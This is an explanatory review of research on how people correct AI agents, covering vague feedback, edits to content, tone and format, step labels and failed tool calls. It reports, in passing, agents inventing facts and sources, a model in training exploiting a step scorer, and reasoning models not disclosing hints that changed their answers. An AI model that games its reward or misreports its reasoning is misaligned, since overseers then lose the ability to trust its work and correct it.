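### How much the messages say

Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 follow-up messages at random from SWE-chat and removed new tasks, confirmations, automatic messages and others that did not qualify, which left 331. Of these, 195 (58.9%) stated a requirement, while 135 (40.8%) only named a discrepancy.

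Most of the stated requirements were preferences about how the agent should work or present its results, which appeared in 39.6% of all 331 messages. Another 16.6% specified what the finished task had to achieve, and 2.7% supplied background. Tang and colleagues left out preferences, so their symptoms probably understate how much developers care about format, tone and working habits. Liu and colleagues did not subdivide the preferences, so the shares for format, tone and working habits within the 39.6% are unknown.

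On the three levels of specificity, the 135 messages without a requirement reach at most the problem level, but a message at that level can still be precise. In one of Tang and colleagues' episodes, a developer pasted in a failed test's report, which showed the expected value and the value the code produced. The developer didn't say what to change, but the report narrowed the search to one check.

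Other complaints of this sort are easy to miss. In the episode about endless scrolling, the developer asked "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent took this as a request for information and explained that there was no need to navigate manually. By contrast, the developer whose slides changed shape wrote "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape", giving the agent the fix without explaining the mistake.

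Baumann and colleagues studied precision across whole sessions by sorting users into types. The most common type, the "expert nitpicker", keeps the same goal throughout and makes detailed technical corrections. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent. A language model assigned these types and matched the human labels 69% of the time.

Liu and colleagues used a model to help code the 331 messages and reviewed the ambiguous and long ones, along with some random examples, but they report no figure for agreement between people. The broad finding that a large minority of messages name a problem without saying what the user wants is more reliable than the exact percentages.

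All three analyses use SWE-chat, so they don't independently confirm one another. The developers in the dataset are also unusual because they adopted a new tool early and published their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire.io, the tool that collected the logs. Sessions in which a developer abandoned the agent's work altogether may be missing from the dataset.

### Why users give vague feedback or none

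A reader can tell from logs that a message is vague, but not why. For *Feedback by Design*, researchers interviewed 16 users of conversational agents. Eleven had experience with complex tasks such as coding and research, and five mostly used the agents for simpler ones such as general questions and language learning.

The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback. In each, a failure by the agent makes users less inclined to help it recover.

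The first barrier is a loss of common ground. Ten of the 16 people complained that agents lose track of what a conversation is about. Many responded by starting a new chat or doing the work themselves, so the agent got no correction. The second barrier is that answers are hard to verify. Agents invent facts and sources, and checking everything takes time, so users skim the answer and may accept errors they would have corrected if they had noticed them.

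The third barrier is communication. Some participants knew what they wanted but could not put it into words, and the agents rarely asked questions that would have helped. The last barrier is informativeness. When agents changed too much or left things out, users replied with something like "try again" because explaining fully felt like too much work, and one participant said they repeated a prompt out of "sheer laziness".

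Several of the inexperienced users gave no feedback because they hadn't realised they could, or because the agent had never asked for any.

These explanations call for different remedies. Someone who doesn't know that feedback is possible needs to be invited to give it, while someone who can't describe a fault may need a way to point at it. The researchers built several such aids into FeedbackGPT, a chat interface running on GPT-4o. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or undo a change. They could also open a panel of model-generated questions meant to help them refine a vague complaint.

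Twenty people then completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT. The researchers judged every message in which a participant tried to correct or guide the system.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% (difference not significant) |
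| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

A second person independently coded a fifth of the messages. Agreement was very high, with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranging from 0.88 to 1 (perfect agreement). This suggests people can judge consistently whether a comment gives the agent something to act on, at least on a limited writing task.

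The interface made feedback more specific, but its wording was not much clearer. Participants still wrote messages such as "Need one more version". Some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages, which the software added to the user's message along with the comments.

Participants didn't rate the final results any better either. Output quality averaged 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and productivity ratings were almost identical. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. The experiment tested all the aids together, so it can't show which ones helped. The tasks also involved writing from personal experience, which gave participants knowledge that the model lacked. People supervising an agent's database searches may find it harder to tell what went wrong.

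### What users try when a chat goes wrong

In a much larger study of ordinary chats, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford team was one of three outside groups in a pilot described in Anthropic's *enabling independent research*. The team wrote the classification rules, and Anthropic ran them on the conversations and returned grouped results. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, including Claude Code, so it is only indirect evidence about how people correct agents.

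Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations, and users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those. The researchers called friction productive when it led to clarification, refinement or learning. People's requests were usually vague to begin with. The most common score for users' specificity was 2, near the vague end of the scale, although requests became more specific as the stakes rose.

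Some user responses seem to have worked slightly better than others. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that, in the study, challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time, asking for something simpler 80.3%, and correcting a specific factual error 76.8%. Rephrasing the same request failed 19.8% of the time.

Illingworth concludes that users should challenge the reasoning and stop rewriting their prompts, but the numbers only weakly support that advice. Rephrasing failed 19.8% of the time, so it may have worked almost 80% of the time, about as often as the recommended moves. If some outcomes were neither productive nor failed, rephrasing worked less often than that, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how much less.

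The gap between 81.5% and 76.8% is also small, and users choose their response to suit the problem. Someone who understands a subject well enough to challenge the reasoning may do better whatever they write. Shao and colleagues received only grouped data, so they could not follow individual conversations.

For each classification, the team compared a model's labels with their own on only ten conversations from another dataset, and rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. Because they used those conversations to tune the instructions, the perfect match doesn't show how well the instructions work on new ones.

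Illingworth also examined 366 of their own sessions, which did include work with Claude Code. When something went wrong, Illingworth said so and left the machine to fix it 71.8% of the time, rephrased the request 22.9%, named a specific error 3.8% and challenged the reasoning 1.5%. This is only one person's habit, but Illingworth is a professor who has spent years telling students to give each other more useful feedback, so knowing what good feedback looks like evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will give it to an agent.

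### What users tell each other, and what they miss

People also complain about agents to one another, sometimes mentioning faults they never raised with the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums and found 4,367 that described a failure after someone delegated work to an agent. The researchers identified 6,623 instances of failure and sorted them into MANDATE, a taxonomy with 23 categories in seven groups.

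About 35% of the posts described more than one category of failure. Similarly, 30% of Tang and colleagues' episodes had more than one symptom. A feedback form that accepted only one label would lose part of the complaint in roughly a third of cases.

The number of posts doesn't show how often agents fail, because people choose which experiences to write about and may be more inclined to report a deleted database than an awkward layout. Forums devoted to Claude, Cursor and GitHub Copilot supplied 74% of the failure posts, so this evidence probably also leans towards coding.

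In each of these studies, almost everyone was using the agent to get something done rather than judging it as a job, and their knowledge of the subject varied. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise in the subject. Many users are experts, but they are still likely to correct whatever gets in the way of their own task.

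Users may not notice a fault that doesn't interfere with their work. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code that developers kept. It reported 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote nearly all of the code and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session.

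## How are corrections of content, tone and format given and checked?

A reviewer can judge content, tone and format from an agent's final answer alone, but each needs a different check. Someone has to compare a corrected fact with evidence. A reader who knows the audience usually has to judge a corrected tone, while a program can check many format rules. Most of the research concerns systems that only write a text, such as a summary or a medical note, so it applies more to agents' answers than to how agents reach them.

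### Content accuracy

A usable correction gives the claim, the right value and the evidence, which lets somebody else verify it. For example, a correction to an airline agent could read: "You quoted a $75 change fee. The storm waiver removes it for every fare class, so the fee is $0." Saying only "The $75 fee is wrong" would leave the agent to guess the right fee.

A person needs the evidence to give such a correction. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. Some had found drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy order. Only someone who had been in the room could easily spot these mistakes.

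A companion study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared the drafts of 200 notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. The researchers coded 713 edited passages, some with more than one code. Changes to tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). An edit like this identifies the claim and gives a replacement value, but doesn't give the evidence for the change. The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the edits were medically correct, so the percentages don't measure how often the tool was wrong.

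Some mistakes involve more than one wrong value. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed answers to scholarly questions without first seeing a list of possible errors. All ten reported some kind of incorrect answer, and several described answers that confused two technical concepts. A correction to such an answer has to explain how the concepts differ, because changing one word would leave the confusion in the rest of the answer.

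Experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (2026), a project on fact-checking AI-written research reports, experts first label claims using their own judgement and say how confident they are. They then read a checking agent's verdicts and reasons, and change their labels if the agent has better evidence. The instructions warn them that both sets of labels contain errors. This lets experts correct their mistakes, though some may give in to an agent that merely argues well.

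### Detect, critique, refine

In 2024, it was common to ask one language model to find the errors in a text and describe them, and then to revise the text. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, divided the work into three steps for summaries of documents:

1. **Detect.** A small checking model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the source document. If it flags nothing, the summary stays as it is.
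2. **Critique.** For each flagged sentence, a second model identifies the faulty words, explains why they are wrong and suggests a fix.
3. **Refine.** A third model receives all the critiques together and edits the summary, changing as little as possible.

Models gave all the feedback. One test used versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, that the researchers had trained to write critiques and make edits. The share of interview summaries that passed MiniCheck rose by 22 percentage points, but by only 7 points when the editing model got a general instruction to improve accuracy instead of the critiques. MiniCheck both selected the sentences to fix and scored the results, which favours the method. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated 17% of the revised summaries better than the originals, 1% worse and the rest equal. More than half of the original summaries had no errors to fix.

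The critiques were also more useful when they explained the error. GPT-4's accuracy score for the interview summaries rose by 0.19 on a five-point scale when the critiques only marked where the error was, and by 0.39 when they included a reason and a suggested fix.

The detection step improved the results of weak critics but worsened those of a strong one. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the critiques with explanations that people had already written of the errors in the interview summaries. Without the detector, the trained Llama model almost always reported "no error" and matched only 1% of the human explanations. With the detector, it matched 58%. GPT-4 matched 76% without the detector and 61% with it, probably because it never received the errors that MiniCheck had missed.

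An agent's answer often has no single source document to check against. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, therefore split an answer into single claims, search the web for evidence on each, and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. A model then rewrites the answer using a list of the false claims, the evidence about them and any claims that the search could not settle. The main measure is factual precision:

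factual precision = claims supported by evidence ÷ all claims in the answer

Precision rose by 0.21 on average on a set of everyday questions, half of which had answers that a model had deliberately filled with errors. People then checked 30 of the corrections and found more damage than the gain in precision suggests. The method fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. It lost 27.7% of the correct claims, and the rest were partly preserved or impossible to judge. The average answer had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so a typical repair fixed about 1.5 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

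Precision can rise despite such losses. If an answer has three correct claims and two wrong ones, its precision is 0.6. Deleting both wrong claims and one correct one raises it to 1.0, although the reader now learns less. In these tests, however, an automatic count of supported claims rose slightly, perhaps because the rewrites added new ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran their method on 100 claims that were already true but had some conflicting evidence. An LLM judge found that 60% to 87% of the claims kept their meaning, depending on the model. The rest got worse or at least changed for no reason. Checks of a content correction should therefore cover claims that were already right, as well as the one that was wrong.

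### Tone

The tone correction "One apology is enough" is unusually easy to check because a program can count apologies. "Sound more professional" is much harder to check, but it becomes more usable if the person giving it points to a passage, says who will read it and offers a rewrite.

The same wording can suit one audience and not another. In the interviews by Guo and colleagues, one clinician complained that the tool wrote "black stool" where a medical note should say "patient denies melena". Another clinician wanted plainer language in summaries for patients, who may not know what melena is. An agent that applied either correction everywhere would use the wrong wording for some readers.

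Standards also vary from person to person. The pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that individual physicians changed an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of the AI-drafted words. Personal taste explains only part of that range, which also reflects factual edits and differences between specialties.

People may also dislike a tone but not correct it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some physicians found the drafts overly nice, but in the examples they kept the pleasantries and edited the substance. A developer who looked only at the edits would think the tone was fine.

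*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) gives the most detailed classification of style edits. Eight writers with training in creative writing edited 200 model-written paragraphs and described each problem in their own words, which produced about 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories. Eighteen writers then used the categories to label 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, most of them fiction.

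| Category | Share of edits | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Split a long sentence in two |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | Cut something the reader can infer |
| Cliché | 17% | Replace a feeling that settles "like a heavy blanket" |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense | 17% together | Replace an ornate description of crying with "She cried." |

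The writers chose "other" for only ten edits, so the list covered their complaints well. But it is a list for literary prose, and none of its categories covers rudeness, flattery or too many apologies, which matter more when an agent is serving customers.

Writers agreed more about where the problems were than about what to call them. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, their overlap score for the passages they changed was 0.57 out of 1, and it fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. For example, two of them objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one called it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition. Both labels are reasonable and would lead to the same cut. A system that uses tone corrections should probably rely more on the marked passage and the rewrite than on the label.

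In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors mark problems in news articles and answers to search questions. The copy-editors agreed less about tone than about facts, even after three rounds of discussion about how to use the labels. On Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.75 for factual problems and 0.24 for tone. The gap was smaller on kappa, which tends to give low scores when a label is very common or very rare. Kappa for the three copy-editors together was 0.18 for factual problems and 0.01 for tone.

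With so little agreement, the best way to test an edit to tone is often to ask people which version they prefer. In the 2024 study, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs without knowing who had edited them. With 1 as the best, the average rank was 1.5 for the version edited by a writer, 2.0 for the version edited by a model and 2.5 for the unedited version. Whether a writer or a model had picked the passages to change made almost no difference. The models were weaker at rewriting the passages, because they were good at simplifying ornate prose but mostly bad at adding specific detail.

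They were models from 2024, and newer ones may well write better. Even so, adding detail is a risky way for an agent to fix its writing. If the airline agent invented details to make a reply to a customer more vivid, as a novelist can, it would be making up facts.

LLM judges make these comparisons cheaper, but they have not always judged well. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) collected 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, most of them by experts. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, chose the better text little more often than chance. A model trained on the writers' edits from the earlier study was right 74% of the time. The evidence on general-purpose judges is now old, but the study shows that a model can learn about style from expert edits.

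Correcting tone can also change the content. Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to" in the AI-drafted notes, and Guo and colleagues coded such edits as language and style. But the next doctor would understand from "likely" that the diagnosis is uncertain, and an agent asked to sound more confident might delete the word.

*Science or Slop?* (2026), a recent project on AI-written scientific papers, tries to prevent this kind of damage. An editing model receives a list of passages flagged for any of six bad writing patterns, with a suggested direction for each repair. It must make the smallest edit that removes the pattern, and it may not change reported numbers or add or remove cited works. It can leave a passage alone if the repair would add unnecessary text. A review step reverses bad changes and passes the reasons to the next round. The editing model is not given a score, so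 it cannot optimize for one.

### Format

Format corrections are often the easiest to state completely. A user who says "I asked for a table" needs to add little more than the names of the columns. Anyone who uses the output can give such a correction, and so can a program. If an agent has to return JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, one missing bracket makes the whole answer unreadable to the receiving program, which reports an error at once.

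Suppose the airline turns the customer's complaint into a rule: "List the available flights in a table with the flight number, departure time and price." A program could check a reply in three steps:

1. Look for a table, and reject the reply if there is none.
2. Read the column headings, and reject the reply if any of the three is missing.
3. Count the rows, and reject the reply if the number differs from the number of flights that the search tool returned.

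The agent's original paragraph fails the first step. A table with all three flights passes, even if the agent has swapped two of the prices. To catch that, the program would have to compare every cell with the search results, and it would then be checking content as well as format. The program would also wrongly reject a reply that listed only the morning flights because the customer had asked for only those.

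Even very simple rules need some care to check. For example, a program that enforced a ban on emojis by searching for characters with the Unicode "emoji" property would reject any answer containing a digit. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, gives the digits 0 to 9 this property because they form part of the keycap emojis.

Length is easy to measure, but people usually want an answer without padding rather than a particular number of words. How long that answer should be depends on the question.

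### What finance professionals asked for

Microsoft researchers Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) show in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* how comments on both content and format can become rules and repairs. They gathered 3,853 critiques from 411 business professionals on answers to 520 questions about publicly traded companies. Most of the professionals were not specialists in the exact subject of a question, but they regularly read or wrote business briefs.

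Each participant saw three chatbots' answers side by side. They chose the best for content, format and overall quality, then wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. They also said whether the question was relevant to their own work. A question took them less than five minutes, whereas the researchers estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write an answer from scratch. Suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or had five words or fewer.

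The researchers read the 1,042 evaluations from the first round and sorted the comments into themes. The most common requests were for better section headings (20% of evaluations), summaries or tables (18%), sources (13%) and a shorter answer (6%). Some comments led to rules that applied to almost every answer, such as keeping emojis out of business documents. Others were about one answer, such as those on a question about T-Mobile's profit margin over five years, where one participant wanted the latest year first and a chart below the table, and another wanted figures for 2025.

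Ling and colleagues also had a language model analyse the comments, and used its analysis for the next stage because the model was faster and produced broader recommendations. The model added expectations that the participants had not always stated, such as comparisons with competitors. These may be good ideas, but a developer reading the resulting list of standards can't tell which standards came from an expert.

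A model then revised the answers once using the written critiques and once given only which answer the participants had preferred, from which it had to infer why. For the 50 questions on which the first group had agreed most, another 100 professionals rated the original and both revisions without knowing which was which.

| Version | Average rating out of 10 | Questions on which it scored highest |
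|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised using critiques | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised using votes only | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original, but the difference between them was not significant. The improvement was modest, at less than half a point, though the originals were already the favourites from the first round. The T-Mobile answer improved much more, from 5.7 to 8.3 with critiques and to 7.8 with votes.

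Weak answers gained up to 4 points after revision, while the strongest lost 2.2 on average. Ling and colleagues suggest that unnecessary restructuring harmed answers that were already good. That is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if the revisions had no effect. Each answer had only about ten ratings, so some of the very high original scores were probably due to chance, and the revised versions would then tend to score lower. Leaving good answers alone is still sensible, since revising them costs money and may introduce errors.

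The length rule in this study also shows why a program's verdict on format shouldn't always be final. The instructions told the model to keep each revision within 20% of the original length:

0.8 × original length ≤ revised length ≤ 1.2 × original length

One answer had 1,643 words and digressed about the company's vision. The length rule allowed a revision of 1,315 to 1,971 words, but the model, using only the votes, cut the answer to 478. A program that enforced the rule would have rejected this revision, even though it was better than the critique-based one, which kept much of the irrelevant material. Ling and colleagues describe it as an example of what the vote-based method did well.

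Neither such a program nor a rating of overall quality would show whether the figures in a revised answer are right. The critique-based instructions told the model to draw on its own "domain expertise" when a suggestion needed outside knowledge. Revision can introduce invented facts, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, so the participant who asked for 2025 figures might have got a well-formatted table with a made-up number. The researchers advise against relying on their method for precise numbers without further checks.

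## How are corrections of reasoning steps and tool use given and checked?

To correct a reasoning step or a tool call, someone usually has to read the agent's trajectory, because the final answer may show that something went wrong but seldom shows where. Ordinary software records what the agent sent to a tool and what came back, but the model writes the reasoning text itself and may have reached its answer in another way. In most of the experiments on these corrections, the feedback came from programs or language models rather than people, and several of the agents were far smaller than those people use in 2026.

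### Marking the first wrong step

Suppose the airline agent has to work out what two passengers owe for moving to a later flight. Their old tickets cost $180 each and the new ones cost $230. They have a $40 voucher, and their chosen seats add $10 in total.

| Step | What the agent writes | Reviewer's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 − 180 = 50 per passenger | Correct |
| 2 | 50 × 2 = 100 for both | Correct |
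| 3 | 100 − 40 = 70 after the voucher | Wrong |
| 4 | 70 + 10 = 80 with the seats | Not labelled |

The right total is $70. A reviewer who sees only the answer can say that $80 is wrong, while one who labels each step marks step 3 as wrong and stops there, since step 4 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Step labels also catch answers that are right by luck. If the agent had forgotten the seat charge, it would have quoted the correct $70 despite the mistake in step 3.

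Training on such labels is called process supervision, while outcome supervision uses only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school arithmetic and found that they led to similar shares of correct answers. However, fewer correct answers came from faulty reasoning when the training used step labels or a scoring model that imitated them.

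For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels from people, who stopped at the first mistake. A model trained on the labels then estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied the estimates:

score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the four steps above got 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.04, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Picking the best-scoring attempt out of many gave the right answer to 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% when the scoring model was trained only on final answers.

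Process supervision has since become less popular as a way to train reasoning models. In its January 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed step-scoring models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps hard to define and to judge automatically, and a model in training could learn to exploit the scorer. Researchers are still studying how to assign credit to single steps, as Zhang's survey shows. Step labels are also used in much of the 2026 research on agent failures, where people or models mark the step that caused a run to fail. This is nearly the same task as labelling reasoning steps, but on a longer record.

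### Editing the reasoning in place

Users ordinarily correct a reasoning step by writing a comment underneath and letting the model try again, which leaves the wrong step in the conversation. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in which the user edits the faulty passage and deletes any later text that depends on it, and the model continues from there. In the fare example, a reviewer would change 70 to 60 in step 3 and delete step 4, and the model would write a new step 4.

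The researchers compared this with follow-up comments, using tasks in competition mathematics, science, many academic subjects, programming and logic puzzles. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and gave the smaller ones ten rounds of feedback. No person took part in these tests. GPT-5-mini, which had the correct answers, pointed out the earliest critical error and suggested a fix without revealing the answer, and it also made the edits. For the logic puzzles, a solver program identified wrong cells and gave their correct values.

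In-place editing led to higher accuracy on all five benchmarks. For two of the models, Choi and colleagues also tried an intermediate version that gave the model the edited answer as a new message below the old conversation.

| Test and model | Before feedback | Follow-up comments | Edited answer as a message | In-place editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
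| Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Science, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Science, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On the science questions, most of the gain came from writing the correction into the answer. For Qwen on mathematics, this did not improve accuracy unless the earlier conversation was also removed and the model continued directly from the edit.

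To see what goes wrong with comments, Choi and colleagues compared each answer to the logic puzzles with the next. They measured how many correct cells stayed correct, how many cells named in the feedback the model fixed, and how many other wrong cells it fixed. With comments, more than 90% of correct cells stayed correct in each round. But the models fixed fewer of the named cells as the conversation grew, and eventually less than 10% of the unnamed ones. They seem to have been copying their earlier answers, mistakes included. With in-place editing, they fixed more of the unnamed cells in every round.

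These gains came even though an LLM judge found only 41% of GPT-5-mini's edits to one model's mathematics appropriate. Many edits repaired the error only partly or deleted too much. Choi and colleagues argue that a human expert would do better. This is plausible, but their study with people tested a different task, in which 15 researchers refined summaries of papers they knew well. The participants rated in-place editing above comments on all five questions, with the clearest difference on fatigue, and gave their highest ratings to being free to choose between the two methods. They liked comments for restructuring a text and direct edits for polishing it. One participant said editing was little use "when I don't know how to fix it myself".

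Editing an agent's trajectory doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as cancelling a booking, so the method suits a test copy of the system better than a live one. Most commercial providers also don't let users resume a model's text from an edited point.

A correction can also be checked by resuming the agent from the corrected step in a test copy. For *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators replaced the step they blamed for a coding agent's failure with a corrected one, left everything before it unchanged, and resumed the agent. If the new run succeeds, the original step probably contributed to the failure, though it may not have been the only cause.

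### Displayed reasoning and the real cause of an answer

Correcting reasoning steps assumes that the written steps contributed to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models gave different grounds for their answers. Both models are nearly two years old, so current rates may differ.

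A reviewer could correct every sentence of such reasoning without addressing the cause of the error. For example, if the airline agent writes "this fare class carries a $75 fee" but actually took the figure from a sample conversation in its instructions, a comment about fare classes would not fix the problem.

Choi and colleagues' edits to written reasoning changed the answers that followed, so the text must have had some influence. A sensible way to check a correction to reasoning is therefore to look at what the agent does afterwards. A developer could give it several similar bookings, including some with no waiver, and look at the fees it quotes and the tools it calls. If the agent writes "I will check for a waiver first" but still charges $75 on a booking with a waiver, the correction has changed only what it writes.

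### What can be wrong with a tool call

"Bad tool call" covers several faults that call for different corrections.

| Fault | Example from an airline agent | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Calls the cancel tool to change a flight | Compare the tool with the customer's request |
| Wrong arguments | Changes the right flight to the wrong date | Compare each value with the request and earlier results |
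| Wrong time | Changes the booking before the customer agrees | Compare the order of messages and calls |
| Needless call | Looks up an unchanged booking three times | See whether anything could have changed in between |
| Missing call | Never opens the waiver | Compare the run with the policy |

Software can immediately reject some faulty tool calls, such as those with missing required arguments, misspelled tool names or dates written the way a person would write them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) uses these errors to imitate common mistakes by small models. But software will accept a correctly formatted date for the wrong Saturday, so a person who knows what the customer wanted has to catch that error.

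Needless calls require more judgement, since a good search often takes several attempts. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators accepted searches with different keywords. But if an agent repeated a query that had already failed, they counted every repeat as contributing to the failure.

When an agent omits a tool call, the trajectory has no line for a reviewer to mark. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing complaints to their causes, has a separate label for missing actions. A usable correction should show where the call belongs, as in "Open the waiver before you calculate the fee."

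### When recording a failed call makes it more likely

The most common correction of tool use is automatic. When a call fails, the software that runs the agent adds the call and its error message to the model's input, and the model tries again. Gumaan tested whether this helps six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

The main test was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar work. Gumaan took a correct call, put a typical mistake into it, and measured how likely each model was to write exactly that call before and after the record showed it failing:

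corrective gain = log(probability before) − log(probability after)

A positive gain means that the record made the mistake less likely, but the gain was negative for all six models. On average, the record multiplied the odds of each token (a short piece of text) in the failed call by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

Under greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Two models never repeated the call exactly, while one did so on 43% of items.

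Copying explains most of this. Language models tend to continue sequences that already appear in their input, so once a model starts repeating an earlier call, it is likely to complete it. To separate copying from a failure to understand the error, Gumaan replaced the error message with a note that did not indicate whether the call had succeeded. The presence of the call still accounted for 83% of the effect. A longer message that named the right argument made no measurable difference, while a message that quoted the failed call again made repetition slightly more likely. A reviewer who pastes the failed call into a comment might therefore encourage the model to repeat it, though Gumaan did not test comments from people.

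Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks under different ways of handling failure.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
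| Block the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the attempt caused the most repetition because a model using greedy decoding writes the same call again when it receives the same input. The input has to change without adding a copy of the mistake. In-place editing does this by replacing the wrong passage with a corrected one.

Less repetition didn't lead to more finished tasks. Blocking the call didn't change the success rate, partly because this very small model often wrote a sentence when it needed to call a tool. Only the plain instruction raised the number of finished tasks, from 10 to 14, though its effect on repetition was too uncertain to count.

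The result may not hold for large agents. Gumaan ran everything on a laptop and tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, but the study can't show whether it disappears at larger sizes. Some indirect evidence suggests that exact repetition is rare in larger models. In a pilot study reported in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times in 30 unassisted coding runs, and moved on each time. Qwen3-Coder-Plus never repeated a call this way.

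### Reminders during a run

Larger models get stuck in less obvious ways. Yang and colleagues built ToolPulse, a program that watches a coding agent's calls and interrupts when it detects one of several warning signs. The researchers group six signs under four headings:

- **Exploration:** the agent searches too widely without narrowing down the problem.
- **Progress:** it makes the same call three times running, repeats a cycle of actions, or keeps working in much the same way over many steps.
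- **Grounding:** it edits a file that it has not looked at.
- **Recovery:** it hits the same error again without having changed anything.

These are mostly needless or badly timed calls. None of the signs would reveal a well-formed call to the wrong tool. ToolPulse also does not act on excessive exploration during the run, because a wide search is sometimes justified. The researchers assessed it afterwards instead.

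They tested four kinds of help on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models. The first and shortest was a reminder that stated what the agent had been doing. The second added fixed advice, and the third put the reminder and the tool's output into a structured format. For the fourth, a second language model wrote advice for the situation. A "real correction" in the table means that the agent dealt with the problem and didn't merely stop the behaviour. An LLM judge decided this for three of the five signs, and fixed rules decided it for the other two.

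| Help | Real corrections after a valid warning | Bugs fixed in 270 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | 101 |
| Short reminder | 67.8% | 105 |
| Reminder with fixed advice | 59.2% | 104 |
| Reminder in a structured format | 52.6% | 99 |
| Advice from a second model | 56.1% | 103 |

The short reminder did best overall. Fixed advice may help when the remedy is obvious. Agents told to read a file before editing it made a real correction in 11 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 after a reminder alone, but these samples are tiny.

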